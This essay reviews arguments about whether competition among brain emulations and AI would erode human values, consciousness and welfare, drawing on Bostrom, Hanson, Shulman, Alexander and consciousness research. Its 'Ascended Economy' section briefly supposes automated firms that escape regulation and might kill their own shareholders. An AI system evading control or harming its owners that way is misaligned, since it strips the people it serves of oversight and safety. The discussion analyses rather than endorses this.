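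Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve valuable displays such as music. First, many displays evolved to attract mates, which uploads would not need to do because they reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove what they can do. Even today, a bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and ownership certificates more than at the applicant's suit and watch, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Third, a costly display need not have any value in itself. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast wealth. Future displays might resemble these ceremonies, or gang violence, more than music.

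For ems, the most serious doubt seems to be that they could prove their ability more easily than through play. An employer could run a saved copy of a candidate through a thousand trial days, and would learn little more from hearing it play the violin. Play would be more likely to survive if it improved ems' work, as Hanson thought some leisure would, but then they would get only as much as was profitable.

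### Dying out or shrinking as a share

Bostrom distinguished two ways that rivals could outcompete eudaemonic agents, those who keep consciousness and worthwhile pursuits. Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources to rivals and die out, as usually happens when one organism displaces another. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept falling.

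The earlier arithmetic covers both cases because it concerns only the ratio between the types. If a population starts with 99 hobbyists and one full-time worker, and the hobbyists replace themselves while the number of workers grows by 1 per cent per generation, after 924 generations there are about 9,800 workers and still 99 hobbyists. No hobbyist has lost anything, but hobbyists now make up 1 per cent of the population.

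Bostrom considered even this outcome a disaster. He compared the competitors to a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He also doubted that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. His concern about lost opportunity applies most strongly to resources that nobody owns yet, which include nearly everything beyond Earth.

### Burning the cosmic commons

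Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race for those resources. Colonists send "seeds", craft equipped to start a colony, towards "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands safely develops its oasis and then launches more seeds. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis. Hanson assumed that nobody could enforce property rights in unsettled oases, since that would mean policing craft that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

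The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is:

G = N / A

N is the number of seeds a colony has the resources to launch, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Waiting longer at an oasis raises N because the colony gains more resources. Seeds that fly farther or faster are less likely to survive, which raises A. The speed of the frontier is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, divided by the time between them.

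Suppose G is greater than 1 at the frontier, so that colonies are multiplying. Some colonies could then pull ahead by launching seeds a little earlier or aiming them a little farther, and accepting heavier losses. Their descendants would become the new frontier, and the same opportunity would remain until G fell to exactly 1. By then, the colonists would be using everything they could spare to spread faster, and a colony might launch an enormous number of seeds, of which one on average would survive to found a colony.

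The same pressure determines how colonists build their seeds. If a fixed proportion of seeds fails over each stretch of the journey, colonists whose seeds can penetrate twice as much dust and debris need to launch only the square root of the original number. In Hanson's example, a million seeds that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard, are worth a trillion plain ones. Colonists who spent those resources on art or comfort would soon fall behind the frontier.

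Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described the model without the mathematics. He thought frontier colonists might still find value and happiness, as poor people have throughout history. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. Those assumptions include little further technical progress, colonists whose behaviour varies and stays stable across generations, and enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, questions the last assumption. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many chances to act. If civilisations send probes over very long distances instead, only a few generations separate the first launch from the last settlement, and competition might lead to different strategies.

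Hanson's 2008 account also gives a reason to doubt that selection would control most of space. The frontier is a thin shell, and most of the settled volume lies far behind it. A colony could launch its seeds and leave a few residents to develop whatever remained. Hanson thought competition would select only weakly against leaving residents behind, because the diverted resources could be a tiny fraction of the total. The residents could hold the colony indefinitely, since conquering it would take more resources than an invader would gain. How they used it would depend on their preferences, which selection would have barely affected.

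Colonists with humane values might even plan for this, racing as hard as anyone while it mattered and living well once no competitor could displace them. Assadi traces the argument to Shulman in 2012, and Paul Christiano developed it the next year. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) expected altruistic values to gain influence over time. The plan works only if the colonists' values survive the race, which might last for millions of years, and if defence takes fewer resources than attack. Under those conditions, Hanson's model would produce a wasteful frontier with a varied and possibly pleasant interior.

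### Superorganisms

Competition could also weaken individual ems' concern for their own survival. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) listed several advantages for groups whose members willingly accept deletion.

The most immediate pressure against human values is the demand for productivity. Shulman thought that using a fresh copy of an em (a brain emulation) at its most alert for each short task, and then deleting it, might multiply output severalfold. An em that cared about its own future would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would cooperate.

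Larger gains might come from experiments. A group could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could do the same with alterations to the simulated brain. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them better workers. An experimenter who sold an improved em would face rampant piracy, because labour would be such a large part of every firm's costs. Members of a superorganism could agree not to flood the market with copies of themselves, and so recover the cost of the research without help from the courts.

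If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overwhelm one that banned them. Shulman also imagined a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than the routine deletion and replacement of its members, once it had built new hardware from the spoils.

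Suitable recruits may already exist. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation that destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might see being deleted and restarted from last night's backup as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Even an em who cared only about her own future selves would want those selves to care about one another.

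Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that organisms and firms enforce a good deal of loyalty internally, but species and nations achieve much less, and he saw no reason to expect ems to be different. Parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions tend to develop different values, and finding and removing these differences takes a lot of resources. Constantly restoring every worker from one saved mind would also reduce innovation, because the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A group can also coordinate badly even if its members share exactly the same values.

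Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation that it would receive certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer support itself. Farmers have long lived under comparable terms, since those who could not get enough food from their land starved. Hanson acknowledged that such deals would select for ems who accepted them peacefully, but he expected much less selection than under Shulman's scheme.

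Hanson's reply is strong on scale, since a million copies of one accountant may trust each other without coming to rule the world. It is less reassuring about values, because his arrangement rewards ems who do not mind dying when their money runs out. Contracts that capture most of the benefits of self-sacrifice may not be enough either. Shulman noted that when wages barely cover hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid another for the resources both need to survive. It is unclear whether superorganisms would have such an advantage, given the drawbacks Hanson described.

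### From ems to all competition

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, extended the argument beyond copying. He began with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for replication, moved some of the new strands to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make protein coats or infect anything. After 74 generations, it had shrunk from 4,500 building blocks to 220, leaving little except the ability to replicate.

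Sotala compared human nature to the discarded parts. People are separate individuals partly because they can't merge their brains, and they keep their desires partly because they can't edit them. If technology removed these limits, someone would use each new freedom, and the result might outcompete everyone who held back. He expected humanity to vanish eventually and doubted that even a singleton could prevent it.

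Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove something that has lost its use. It is weaker evidence of what would lose its use in an economy, because it selected only for speed of replication, while an em must still please an employer or a customer, perhaps in work that calls for humour or sympathy. A reader of Sotala's post also pointed out that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction.

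Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, treated value erosion as one case of a much wider pattern he called a multipolar trap. People compete for some goal, and one of them gets ahead by sacrificing something else they all value. The others must do the same or lose. Eventually everyone is back in the same relative position, but without the thing they sacrificed. Alexander named the pattern after Moloch, a figure in an Allen Ginsberg poem, and found it in arms races, sweatshops, cancer, fish farms that pollute a shared lake, and governments that cut taxes and regulations to lure businesses from one another. In his simplest example, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, until no artists remain.

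Alexander listed four things that currently hold such traps in check. Resources are sometimes abundant enough for people to waste them. Physical limits restrain exploitation, as when a slave owner finds that exhausted slaves produce less. Competitors often have to satisfy people to win, so a coffee plantation must grow coffee that customers like and offer conditions that workers will accept. Governments or social norms can also coordinate behaviour. He thought technology could weaken all four. Minds that copy themselves would use up spare resources, drugs could keep exhausted workers going, and a plantation with robot coffee pickers would no longer have to satisfy workers.

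His account is broader than Bostrom's, but it conflates two processes with different consequences, which Assadi separates. Competition can force people to act against their values, or it can change which values people have. Two countries in an arms race may both prefer peace and would disarm if they could trust each other, so a treaty can undo the damage. On the rats' island, the animals that wanted art have died out, so even if the survivors learned to cooperate perfectly, they would have no reason to bring it back.

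The spread of farming shows how much the first process can change. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone came to live by farming, although nobody chose that outcome and few would have picked that way of life. Most of their underlying preferences survived, though, and farmers kept their music, friendships and festivals.

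### Does exact copying leave anything to select?

Digital minds could reproduce with few or no random mutations, because an operator could check each copy against the original before running it. Designers of self-replicating machines could also encrypt the machines' instructions so that almost any random change would be fatal. Physical machines might still pass on faults in other ways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* discusses a robot arm whose construction error makes it build the same error into new arms, even though the blueprint has not changed.

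Bostrom thought selection would still occur, because people already differ enough. Some of them would upload, make as many copies as they could and happily give up leisure. Exact copying would preserve those traits better than human families do, because a copy of an uploaded mind would begin with all the original's convictions. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they are 2 per cent of the population and have eight children per family while others have two, they will be about half the population within three generations. But they also report that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that applied to Quiverfull families, only 1.6 of every eight children would stay to replace two parents, and the movement would shrink.

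Exact copying limits how far selection can go, because it can multiply the most competitive people who have been scanned but cannot produce anyone new. The result might be a world of workaholics who still had a recognisably human sense of humour. The emptier futures that Bostrom and Sotala described would require a continuing supply of new kinds of mind.

Bostrom named several possible sources of variation. Ems might share or recombine mental modules, enhance their abilities, or change as they learned and picked up new ideas. Preventing all of these changes might require a completely static society, which he considered undesirable in itself. Shulman's experiments would be another source, and a dangerous one. If an alteration raised productivity but carried some risk of insanity or changed values, lineages near subsistence might have to adopt it to survive. So the premise of heritable variation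 looks sound for ems, although the most extreme forms of value erosion depend on people or ems deliberately altering minds.

### Does design outpace selection?

Yudkowsky argued that companies do not really evolve, even though successful ones grow and failures go bankrupt. People design a company's complicated features, and bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs worked. *The Selfish Machine* makes a related point in reply to AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument about natural selection among AIs. It argues that something can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions without being a typical case of Darwinian evolution, and that marginal cases need not produce the selfish creatures that biology often does.

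If values change mainly through deliberate design, the outcome depends largely on what the designers want. An employer who edited ems for productivity could remove a love of music in an afternoon, rather than over 924 generations. Competition would still matter because it would determine which employers stayed in business. Bostrom noted that powers that foresaw being outcompeted might cut back on worthwhile activities in advance, so a decline that would otherwise take ages could begin at once.

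Design can also protect values. Assadi points out that human societies change their minds partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, could store complicated goals with error correction, and could return to an earlier saved state if their goals drifted. A civilisation that let such systems make its important decisions might keep its values indefinitely, but it would still have to pay for what it valued. If it protected music, for example, it would be paying for music while its rivals spent the money on growth.

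Design therefore makes the outcome less certain and probably faster. Yudkowsky's conditions are a good reason to reject loose claims that anything that competes must evolve, but they are less reassuring about a market in which competitors can see what works and deliberately build it.

### Would secure property stop the process?

Most people today spend money on things that do nothing for their reproductive success, and the law protects their savings from people who care only about reproducing. If the law also protected the savings of ems (whole brain emulations), an em with capital could keep playing music indefinitely.

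Their share of the world's wealth might still decline. Suppose two clans begin with equal fortunes and each earns 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its earnings on art, so its fortune grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the artistic clan is more than 5,000 times richer than when it started, but its share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to about 29. With secure property, the clan faces a shrinking share rather than extinction. This decline would slow or stop once every resource had an owner and growth ended, because a clan that lived within its income could keep what it had.

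Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on property rights to preserve human values. First, enforcement might fail, either through open robbery or because powerful competitors persuaded governments to pass laws in their favour, and property law could not protect parts of space that nobody yet owned. Second, the owners' values might change, or their descendants might not share them, and property law does not preserve values such as a taste for music. Third, the long-term survival of eudaemonic agents might be a public good. A million people could want such agents to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference, so none would pay for it.

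Economists have begun to study the question formally. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, considers an economy in equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand, while some machines' code varies slightly. He calls the equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces stop the rogue variants from spreading. A market can be in equilibrium and still let a harmful variant spread.

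If enforcement broke down completely, the more efficient side would not necessarily win everything. Bostrom thought a war over resources would probably involve shifting alliances, with eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents on both sides. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting their partners scan them. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the winning coalition, whose other members could not betray them later.

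## How could a rich economy end with nobody to benefit?

The workers in "All-Work-And-No-Fun" give up music and friendship, but they still feel something. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", Bostrom's other scenario in *The Future of Human Evolution*, feeling disappears too. Ems lose it unintentionally as they keep buying services that do parts of their thinking better than they can.

### The Mindless Outsourcers

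The scenario begins with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate single mental abilities, or modules, in an uploaded mind (an "em") and connect them to modules from other ems. Two modules may need training before they can work together. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so suppliers have a reason to adopt it. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

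An em who needs to do her accounts can now rent an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic, and hire a language module to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she can hire a certified executive module, which scans her goals and runs her finances and personal life better than she would. Ems who insist on doing their own thinking, like people who knit their own cardigans, may enjoy it, but they get less done, and more efficient rivals gradually displace them.

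Eventually, there may be no job that a whole human-like mind does best. The economy might then consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, and systems as complex as a brain but organised differently. Bostrom asked whether we would value any of these for their own sake. People feel no remorse about closing a company that no longer serves anyone, and nobody thinks a surgeon wrongs the piece of brain she removes to cure epilepsy. He thought most of us would value an alien system as complex as a brain only if we believed it could have conscious experiences. If none of the systems could, the society would be rich and technically brilliant, but nobody in it would be able to benefit.

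Bostrom did not object to machines replacing biological humans. He thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon, as long as it was conscious and its welfare mattered.

### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom retold the story ten years later in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where he named the arithmetic supplier Gauss-Modules, Inc. and the language service Coleridge Conversations. He called the result "a Disneyland without children", a place full of marvels with no one to enjoy them.

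The book also describes a shorter route to an economy without conscious beings. In the 2004 version, consciousness disappears because ems take themselves apart. By 2014, Bostrom thought the possibility that consciousness would be missing was most salient for AI not copied from a brain, because its structure might differ greatly from ours. Ems might come first, but he expected their era to be brief. Employers could have billions of copies of the smartest researchers work on machine intelligence around the clock, some of them running far faster than any human, and the copies would soon invent the AI that replaced them.

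Pleasure and pain might disappear even if consciousness remained. They motivate people and other animals, but an artificial agent might work better from an explicit representation of each outcome's value. It could then be aware of its work without enjoying or minding it.

In an endnote, Bostrom admitted that it was hard to say whether the systems in his scenario would be conscious, because nobody knows what kinds of systems would emerge from competition or which kinds of structure have experiences. He doubted that asking about moral status instead would help, since the answer might depend on whether the systems could feel anything.

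His argument needs three premises: human-sized minds are not the most efficient unit for doing work, productive work does not require consciousness, and nobody stops the process. The first premise hardly matters if engineers build AI from scratch, because an unconscious system as large as a human mind could displace ems just as well. The argument needs the second premise either way, because a colony of modules that could enjoy things would still benefit from the economy, however strange it was.

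### Are human-sized minds inefficient?

Bostrom conceded that mental modules might not be interchangeable. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Outsourcing would then be almost unworkable, and whole minds would still be employed. But he saw no compelling reason to count on this. Human-like minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which cannot copy their parts or send high-bandwidth signals directly to one another.

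In a footnote to the 2004 paper, he named the economics of firms as relevant background and cited Ronald Coase's 1937 article "The Nature of the Firm", but he did not pursue the connection. Coase had asked why companies employ people when they could buy every task on the open market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing a contract. A firm tends to grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it.

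The same comparison works for a mind. Suppose an em can do a calculation herself for 10 cents' worth of computing. A specialist module charges 2 cents, and sending the numbers and checking the answer costs another cent, so she saves 7 cents by outsourcing. If she wants to know whether an old client is joking, the module still charges 2 cents, but conveying the history of their relationship would cost another 20, so she is better off judging for herself. An em would therefore outsource the abilities that need little context first, and might never outsource those that draw on everything else she knows.

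This partly supports Bostrom's concession, but it doesn't favour human-sized bundles. If context is hard to convey, two ems who work together might save money by permanently merging their memories, and the efficient unit would then be larger than a person. Better standards would also keep making context easier to convey.

Separating an em's modules may be hard. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson answered a mailing list member who considered the brain highly modular and so expected engineers to keep an em's most important memories and discard the clutter. Hanson saw no evidence that brains were more modular than most software, and thought the idea that they would be vastly easier to modify sounded like wishful thinking. If he is right, ems would stay whole for longer, though AI built from scratch could still replace them.

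### Does productive work need consciousness?

In *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the chapter, Grace writes that artificial minds may lose consciousness if being conscious is not the most effective way for them to earn wages. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that a highly capable mind might have little use for consciousness. Humans rely on conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and an experienced driver needs very little of it on a well-known road. In Orbiter's *Will Robots Wake Up?*, she asks what would be unfamiliar to a superintelligence that was already expert in everything, and suggests that consciousness could become obsolete. Schneider (2017) still calls machine consciousness an open question. She hopes that superintelligent AI will be conscious, because it might then respect us as conscious beings.

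Her argument seems weaker for a competitive economy than for a lone superintelligence. A machine without rivals might stop encountering anything new, but one that competed with equally clever machines would keep meeting new products and tactics. If consciousness helps with novelty, the minds that plan strategy might keep it, even if the far more numerous minds doing routine work did not. However, machines may be able to handle novelty without consciousness.

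Alexander imagined a gradual loss in *Book Review* (2016), his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Employers first suppress ems' sexual desires, then use the digital equivalent of stimulants to stop their minds from drifting, and finally take control of their reward centres. Alexander wasn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

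Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that these supposed distractions are useful. Wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who build relationships often get ahead of those who only do the task in front of them. These habits survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expected ems' designers to try repairing and repurposing them before removing them. He could not see how thoughtless workers would be the most productive early in the em era, but he did not promise that this would hold in the long term.

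A commenter on Hanson's post explained why many people would keep looking for things to cut from ems. An em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing could take over a whole industry. If its copies paid 5 per cent of their wages to the researchers who had trimmed it, the researchers would collect 5 per cent of the industry's wages until someone produced an em that needed even less processing.

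The trimmed workers might still be conscious. A person absorbed in a difficult job may be intensely conscious of it, and an em who could think only about contracts might be too. Consciousness could disappear only if designers were able to remove it without making the work worse.

Functionalists have a reason to doubt that a rich economy could end with nobody to benefit. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes computational functionalism as the view that consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computations, whatever hardware they run on. If that view is right, a system that does what a mind does may also be conscious, and designers could not remove the experience while keeping the computations that produce it.

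But customers pay for results, and very different computations can produce the same result, as when a pocket calculator and a child both multiply seven by eight. Functionalism implies that a faithful em would be conscious, but it doesn't guarantee that a redesigned successor would be, even if it satisfied the same customers. Bostrom was still worried, even though his view that silicon minds matter as much as biological ones is close to functionalism. The functionalist reply is reassuring only if the most efficient designs also perform the computations that consciousness requires.

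Biological naturalism, the main rival to functionalism, holds that consciousness occurs only in the right kind of living system. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), this view implies that AI running on computer chips will never be conscious. The same would presumably be true of ems on chips. The economy would then have nobody to benefit from it once ems had replaced the last biological people, even if ems never outsourced any of their thinking.

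### What can consciousness research settle?

Researchers have begun to test AI systems for features that matter in theories of consciousness. *When Should We Protect AI?* builds on a list of fourteen such features, which Butlin and colleagues drew from several theories in 2023. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence from many theories with expert judgements about what particular systems can do. Overall, the evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, although some perspectives favoured it.

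*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* reports that scientists broadly agree that current AI is not conscious, but agree much less about why. If they are right, Bostrom's premise already holds for a good deal of skilled work, since current AI can use language, interpret images and act with some autonomy. The premise might still fail for work that only more advanced systems could do.

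*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises the possibility that the design features that make AI more general may also give rise to consciousness. In that case, firms competing to build more capable AI would create conscious minds even if they didn't mean to. If generality and consciousness merely happen to go together in humans, the same competition might produce machines that only seem conscious. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) argues that intelligence and a feature of consciousness are linked in evolved organisms, but leaves open whether machines need that feature.

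Indicator tests could give some evidence by showing whether AI designs gain or lose these features as they become more productive. But they could not show that the features produce experience, because Butlin and colleagues assume functionalism as a working hypothesis. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that experts do not know which AI systems are conscious and that society will not find out in time. An economy could therefore lose its last conscious member without anyone being able to tell.

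### Could the economy itself become conscious?

Bostrom assumed that companies and states feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. Schwitzgebel challenged that assumption in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialists, who think everything is physical, usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much like us would be too, even if their bodies were very different from ours. Schwitzgebel argued that anyone who accepts conscious aliens with strange enough bodies should also accept that groups whose members are spread out in space can be conscious. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) offers materialists a way to resist this conclusion. If Schwitzgebel is right, an economy made of unconscious modules might have experiences of its own.

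Alexander had already explored a similar possibility in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014). He took seriously Bostrom's fear that competition would eliminate consciousness as well as art and hobbies, but he saw "a very faint glimmer of hope" in the patterns such an economy might form.

He pictured an economy of tiny, extremely fast agents that act almost entirely on reflex, because any agent that ignores its most profitable option soon dies out. Scientists studying a one-metre sphere of this economy in a sealed container would probably not recognise it as an economy. They would see a strange region of space that followed a few simple laws. Different kinds of agent would do best near stars, around asteroids and in empty space, much as different microbes thrive in different places.

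Consciousness might then return on a larger scale. The economy as a whole might behave like an organism, as an ant colony does, but Alexander was more interested in smaller patterns within it, like the whorls in a stream. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, people can build patterns that copy themselves. If patterns in the economy copied themselves too, they might evolve and eventually become intelligent. This could happen without any agent doing anything unprofitable, and the new creatures might mistake the economy beneath them for the laws of physics.

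Simple rules can support self-copying patterns, as they do in the Game of Life, but the rules of an efficient economy might not. Alexander acknowledged that the new creatures could themselves become another layer of mindless competitors. He said the second half of his essay should have been a science fiction story, and he thought a singleton was more likely than the future described there.

### Companies that trade only with each other

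Bostrom's remaining premise is that nobody stops the process. People might not notice anything to stop, because each step would look like an ordinary purchase and a colony of modules could keep talking as if it had feelings. Even a government that wanted to use taxes to protect conscious minds, as Bostrom proposed, would first need at least a rough idea of which systems are conscious.

In 2016, Alexander described how people could lose their place in the economy without any uploads. He first raised the idea in his review of Hanson's book and expanded it in *Ascended Economy?*, crediting the writer Nick Land as an inspiration. His example starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The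 company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops supplying family cars and makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

Each change could raise a company's profits. If every company made the same changes, the economy could keep opening mines and building factories, and might even settle other planets, without benefiting anyone. Alexander called the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

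He reduced the idea to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots and sells them for money or cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for money or cheap robots. They could keep trading until they filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted.

Alexander then raised a serious objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to humans, and later ones sold to those companies or to their suppliers, so human demand should be at the end of the chain, however long it becomes. Humans should also be the ultimate shareholders, since human money financed the first companies. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of companies, but would have little reason to.

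A loop might still form by accident. Alexander mentioned two pricing algorithms that had reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. Small errors could also build up along a chain of suppliers. If each of a hundred layers passed on 99 per cent of what its customers wanted, only about 37 per cent would reach the last layer. But human customers would still notice when the goods they received were useless, and could spend their money elsewhere.

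One reader objected that consumers are harder to automate away than workers. Even if AI made nearly everyone's labour obsolete, the reader wrote, a few million extremely rich people would still own the first AIs. An economy that served only them would be grossly unequal, but someone would still benefit. It would serve nobody only if these owners died out or lost control of their property.

Alexander thought automated companies could be almost impossible to regulate, and that one with the single goal of maximising shareholder value might kill its shareholders if other automated investors could take their place. He did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

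## Would these futures be catastrophes?

People who agree about what competition would produce can still disagree about whether the result would be bad. To keep these questions separate, Assadi uses the neutral term "evolutionary" for a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still be worth having, and a future that someone chose, such as a dictator's, could be terrible.

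Whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how far it falls short of what was possible. Assadi thinks an evolutionary future could plausibly qualify, because the best futures might be many times better than merely good ones, and the traits that win a competition are not always worth having. He leaves open how good life in such a future would be, and notes that futurists are divided.

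### Can a poor life be a good one?

Hanson thinks ems on subsistence wages could be glad to be alive. On The Jim Rutt Show, he pointed out that human wages have been near subsistence for most of history. If such an income made life not worth living, most of our ancestors would have been better off never existing, and few people believe that.

The LessWrong essay *No human life was not a misery until the 1950s* also defends the lives of the poor in earlier times, despite its title. It appeals to the common intuition that it is good to be alive, and adds that people who deny this often act as if they believed it. For example, the author's uncle kept saying he no longer wanted to live, yet he carefully avoided Covid. This is weak evidence, since evolution would have made people afraid of death whether or not they enjoyed their lives.

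Surveys provide more direct evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan cites American data in which roughly 80 per cent of the poorest fifth call themselves very or pretty happy, against 90 per cent of the richest fifth. The gap is small, but poor Americans live far above subsistence. Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires* compares countries, where incomes differ much more. It reports that people in rich countries are happier than people in destitute ones, but stresses that freedom, stable employment and good health also matter, and are all easier to find in wealthier places. A poor em would have perfect health, but its job might last only until its employer wanted the hardware for something else. Poverty could therefore hurt ems less through illness and more through insecurity.

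In the 2015 reading group on *Superintelligence*, Hanson argued that poor ems could live in surroundings we would consider very luxurious. One reader doubted that this would last, because ems who were indifferent to luxury would concentrate better and outcompete the rest. The reply was that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. That seems right for scenery, which takes little computing power to simulate. But free time is expensive because an idle em still occupies a computer, so an em might have luxurious surroundings and no free time to enjoy them.

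### Studying descendants before disowning them

Even a happy em might live in ways that people today would find repellent. In a passage that Grace reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compared his readers to parents thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He said the parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values or an opinion they picked up and could revise. They should also look closely at how the child lives.

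Hanson wanted people to judge their distant descendants with care. Foragers who lived beside farmers often criticised the farmers' way of life, and farmers criticised industrial life. Many of them must have been tempted to disown any descendants who adopted the new ways, and we are those descendants. He advised anyone appalled by the era of brain emulations, or "ems", to find out what its typical residents would enjoy, what would make them proud, and what they would criticise about us. He conceded that someone who still wanted to disown them after doing this might be right. He saw his job as helping people to see their descendants clearly.

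The historical comparison gives people a reason to distrust their first reaction, but it does not show that the earlier critics were wrong. Early farmers were less healthy than foragers, so a forager who studied farming carefully might have had good reason to reject it.

Our own approval is also suspect. When Grace asked why we seem to be doing so much better than our ancestors if evolution does not imply progress, one reader answered that the victors write the history and judge it by their own values. Another replied that some of the improvement is real by anyone's standards, since people have always wanted long and healthy lives and a pharaoh would have envied painless dentistry. The second reply makes the comparison more useful by suggesting that we look for changes both sides would welcome. Ems would offer some, such as freedom from disease and ageing, but their willingness to give up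 music and friendship for work would be much harder to recommend to anyone who did not already share it.

### How descendants might judge us

In "This Is the Dream Time" (2009), Hanson asked what our distant descendants would think of the present. He expected them to be poor but basically happy. They would be poor because no economy can outgrow a freely multiplying population forever. If income per person doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms.

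These descendants would have much in common with our foraging ancestors, who also lived near subsistence and behaved in ways that suited their circumstances. Our own period would be the strange one, because wealth protects us from our mistakes and lets us live long and happily while holding what Hanson called "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values". He imagined our descendants shaking their heads at rich people who had few children and spent their money on things they had seen advertised.

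Hanson counted both the beliefs and the values as delusions, but a love of music cannot be false in the way that a belief about a medicine can, even if people who lack that love have more descendants. Hanson's essay gives good reason to expect many present values to disappear, but this would correct an error only if reproductive success were the right standard for values.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, written in September 2024, almost fifteen years after the essay, he wrote that the question of delusions had distracted him from thinking enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he predicts that our civilisation will probably fall and that others will replace it, perhaps founded by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). He sees a chance to save much of our present civilisation and wants to explore it, so he does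 not seem to think that whatever wins is good enough. He is less sympathetic to fears about technology, and lists AI among the supposed dangers that people have consistently over-regulated.

### What would survive a change of values?

Hanson had set out his view of changing values most fully in "Two Visions of Heritage", a post from the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He wrote that we inherit a vast stock of innovations built into our cells, minds and economic habits. Competition produced most of them, and they include values as well as knowledge. People switch to newer parts of this inheritance when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Ems would leave biology behind but keep human minds and industrial habits. Later, people could make AIs by moving the contents of minds into new mental architectures, so these AIs would be heirs too. Values would keep changing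 throughout. Hanson saw the main duty of the living as avoiding disasters and adding to the stock.

Hanson contrasted this with a caricature of Yudkowsky's vision, in which a team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and forever loves whatever they told it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and asked Hanson to name a change in values that he would regard as an overwhelming disaster. He also asked what good thing Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. Yudkowsky wrote that if the answer was "nothing", people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future.

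Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. One future change he suggested was that ems would be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them survived. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

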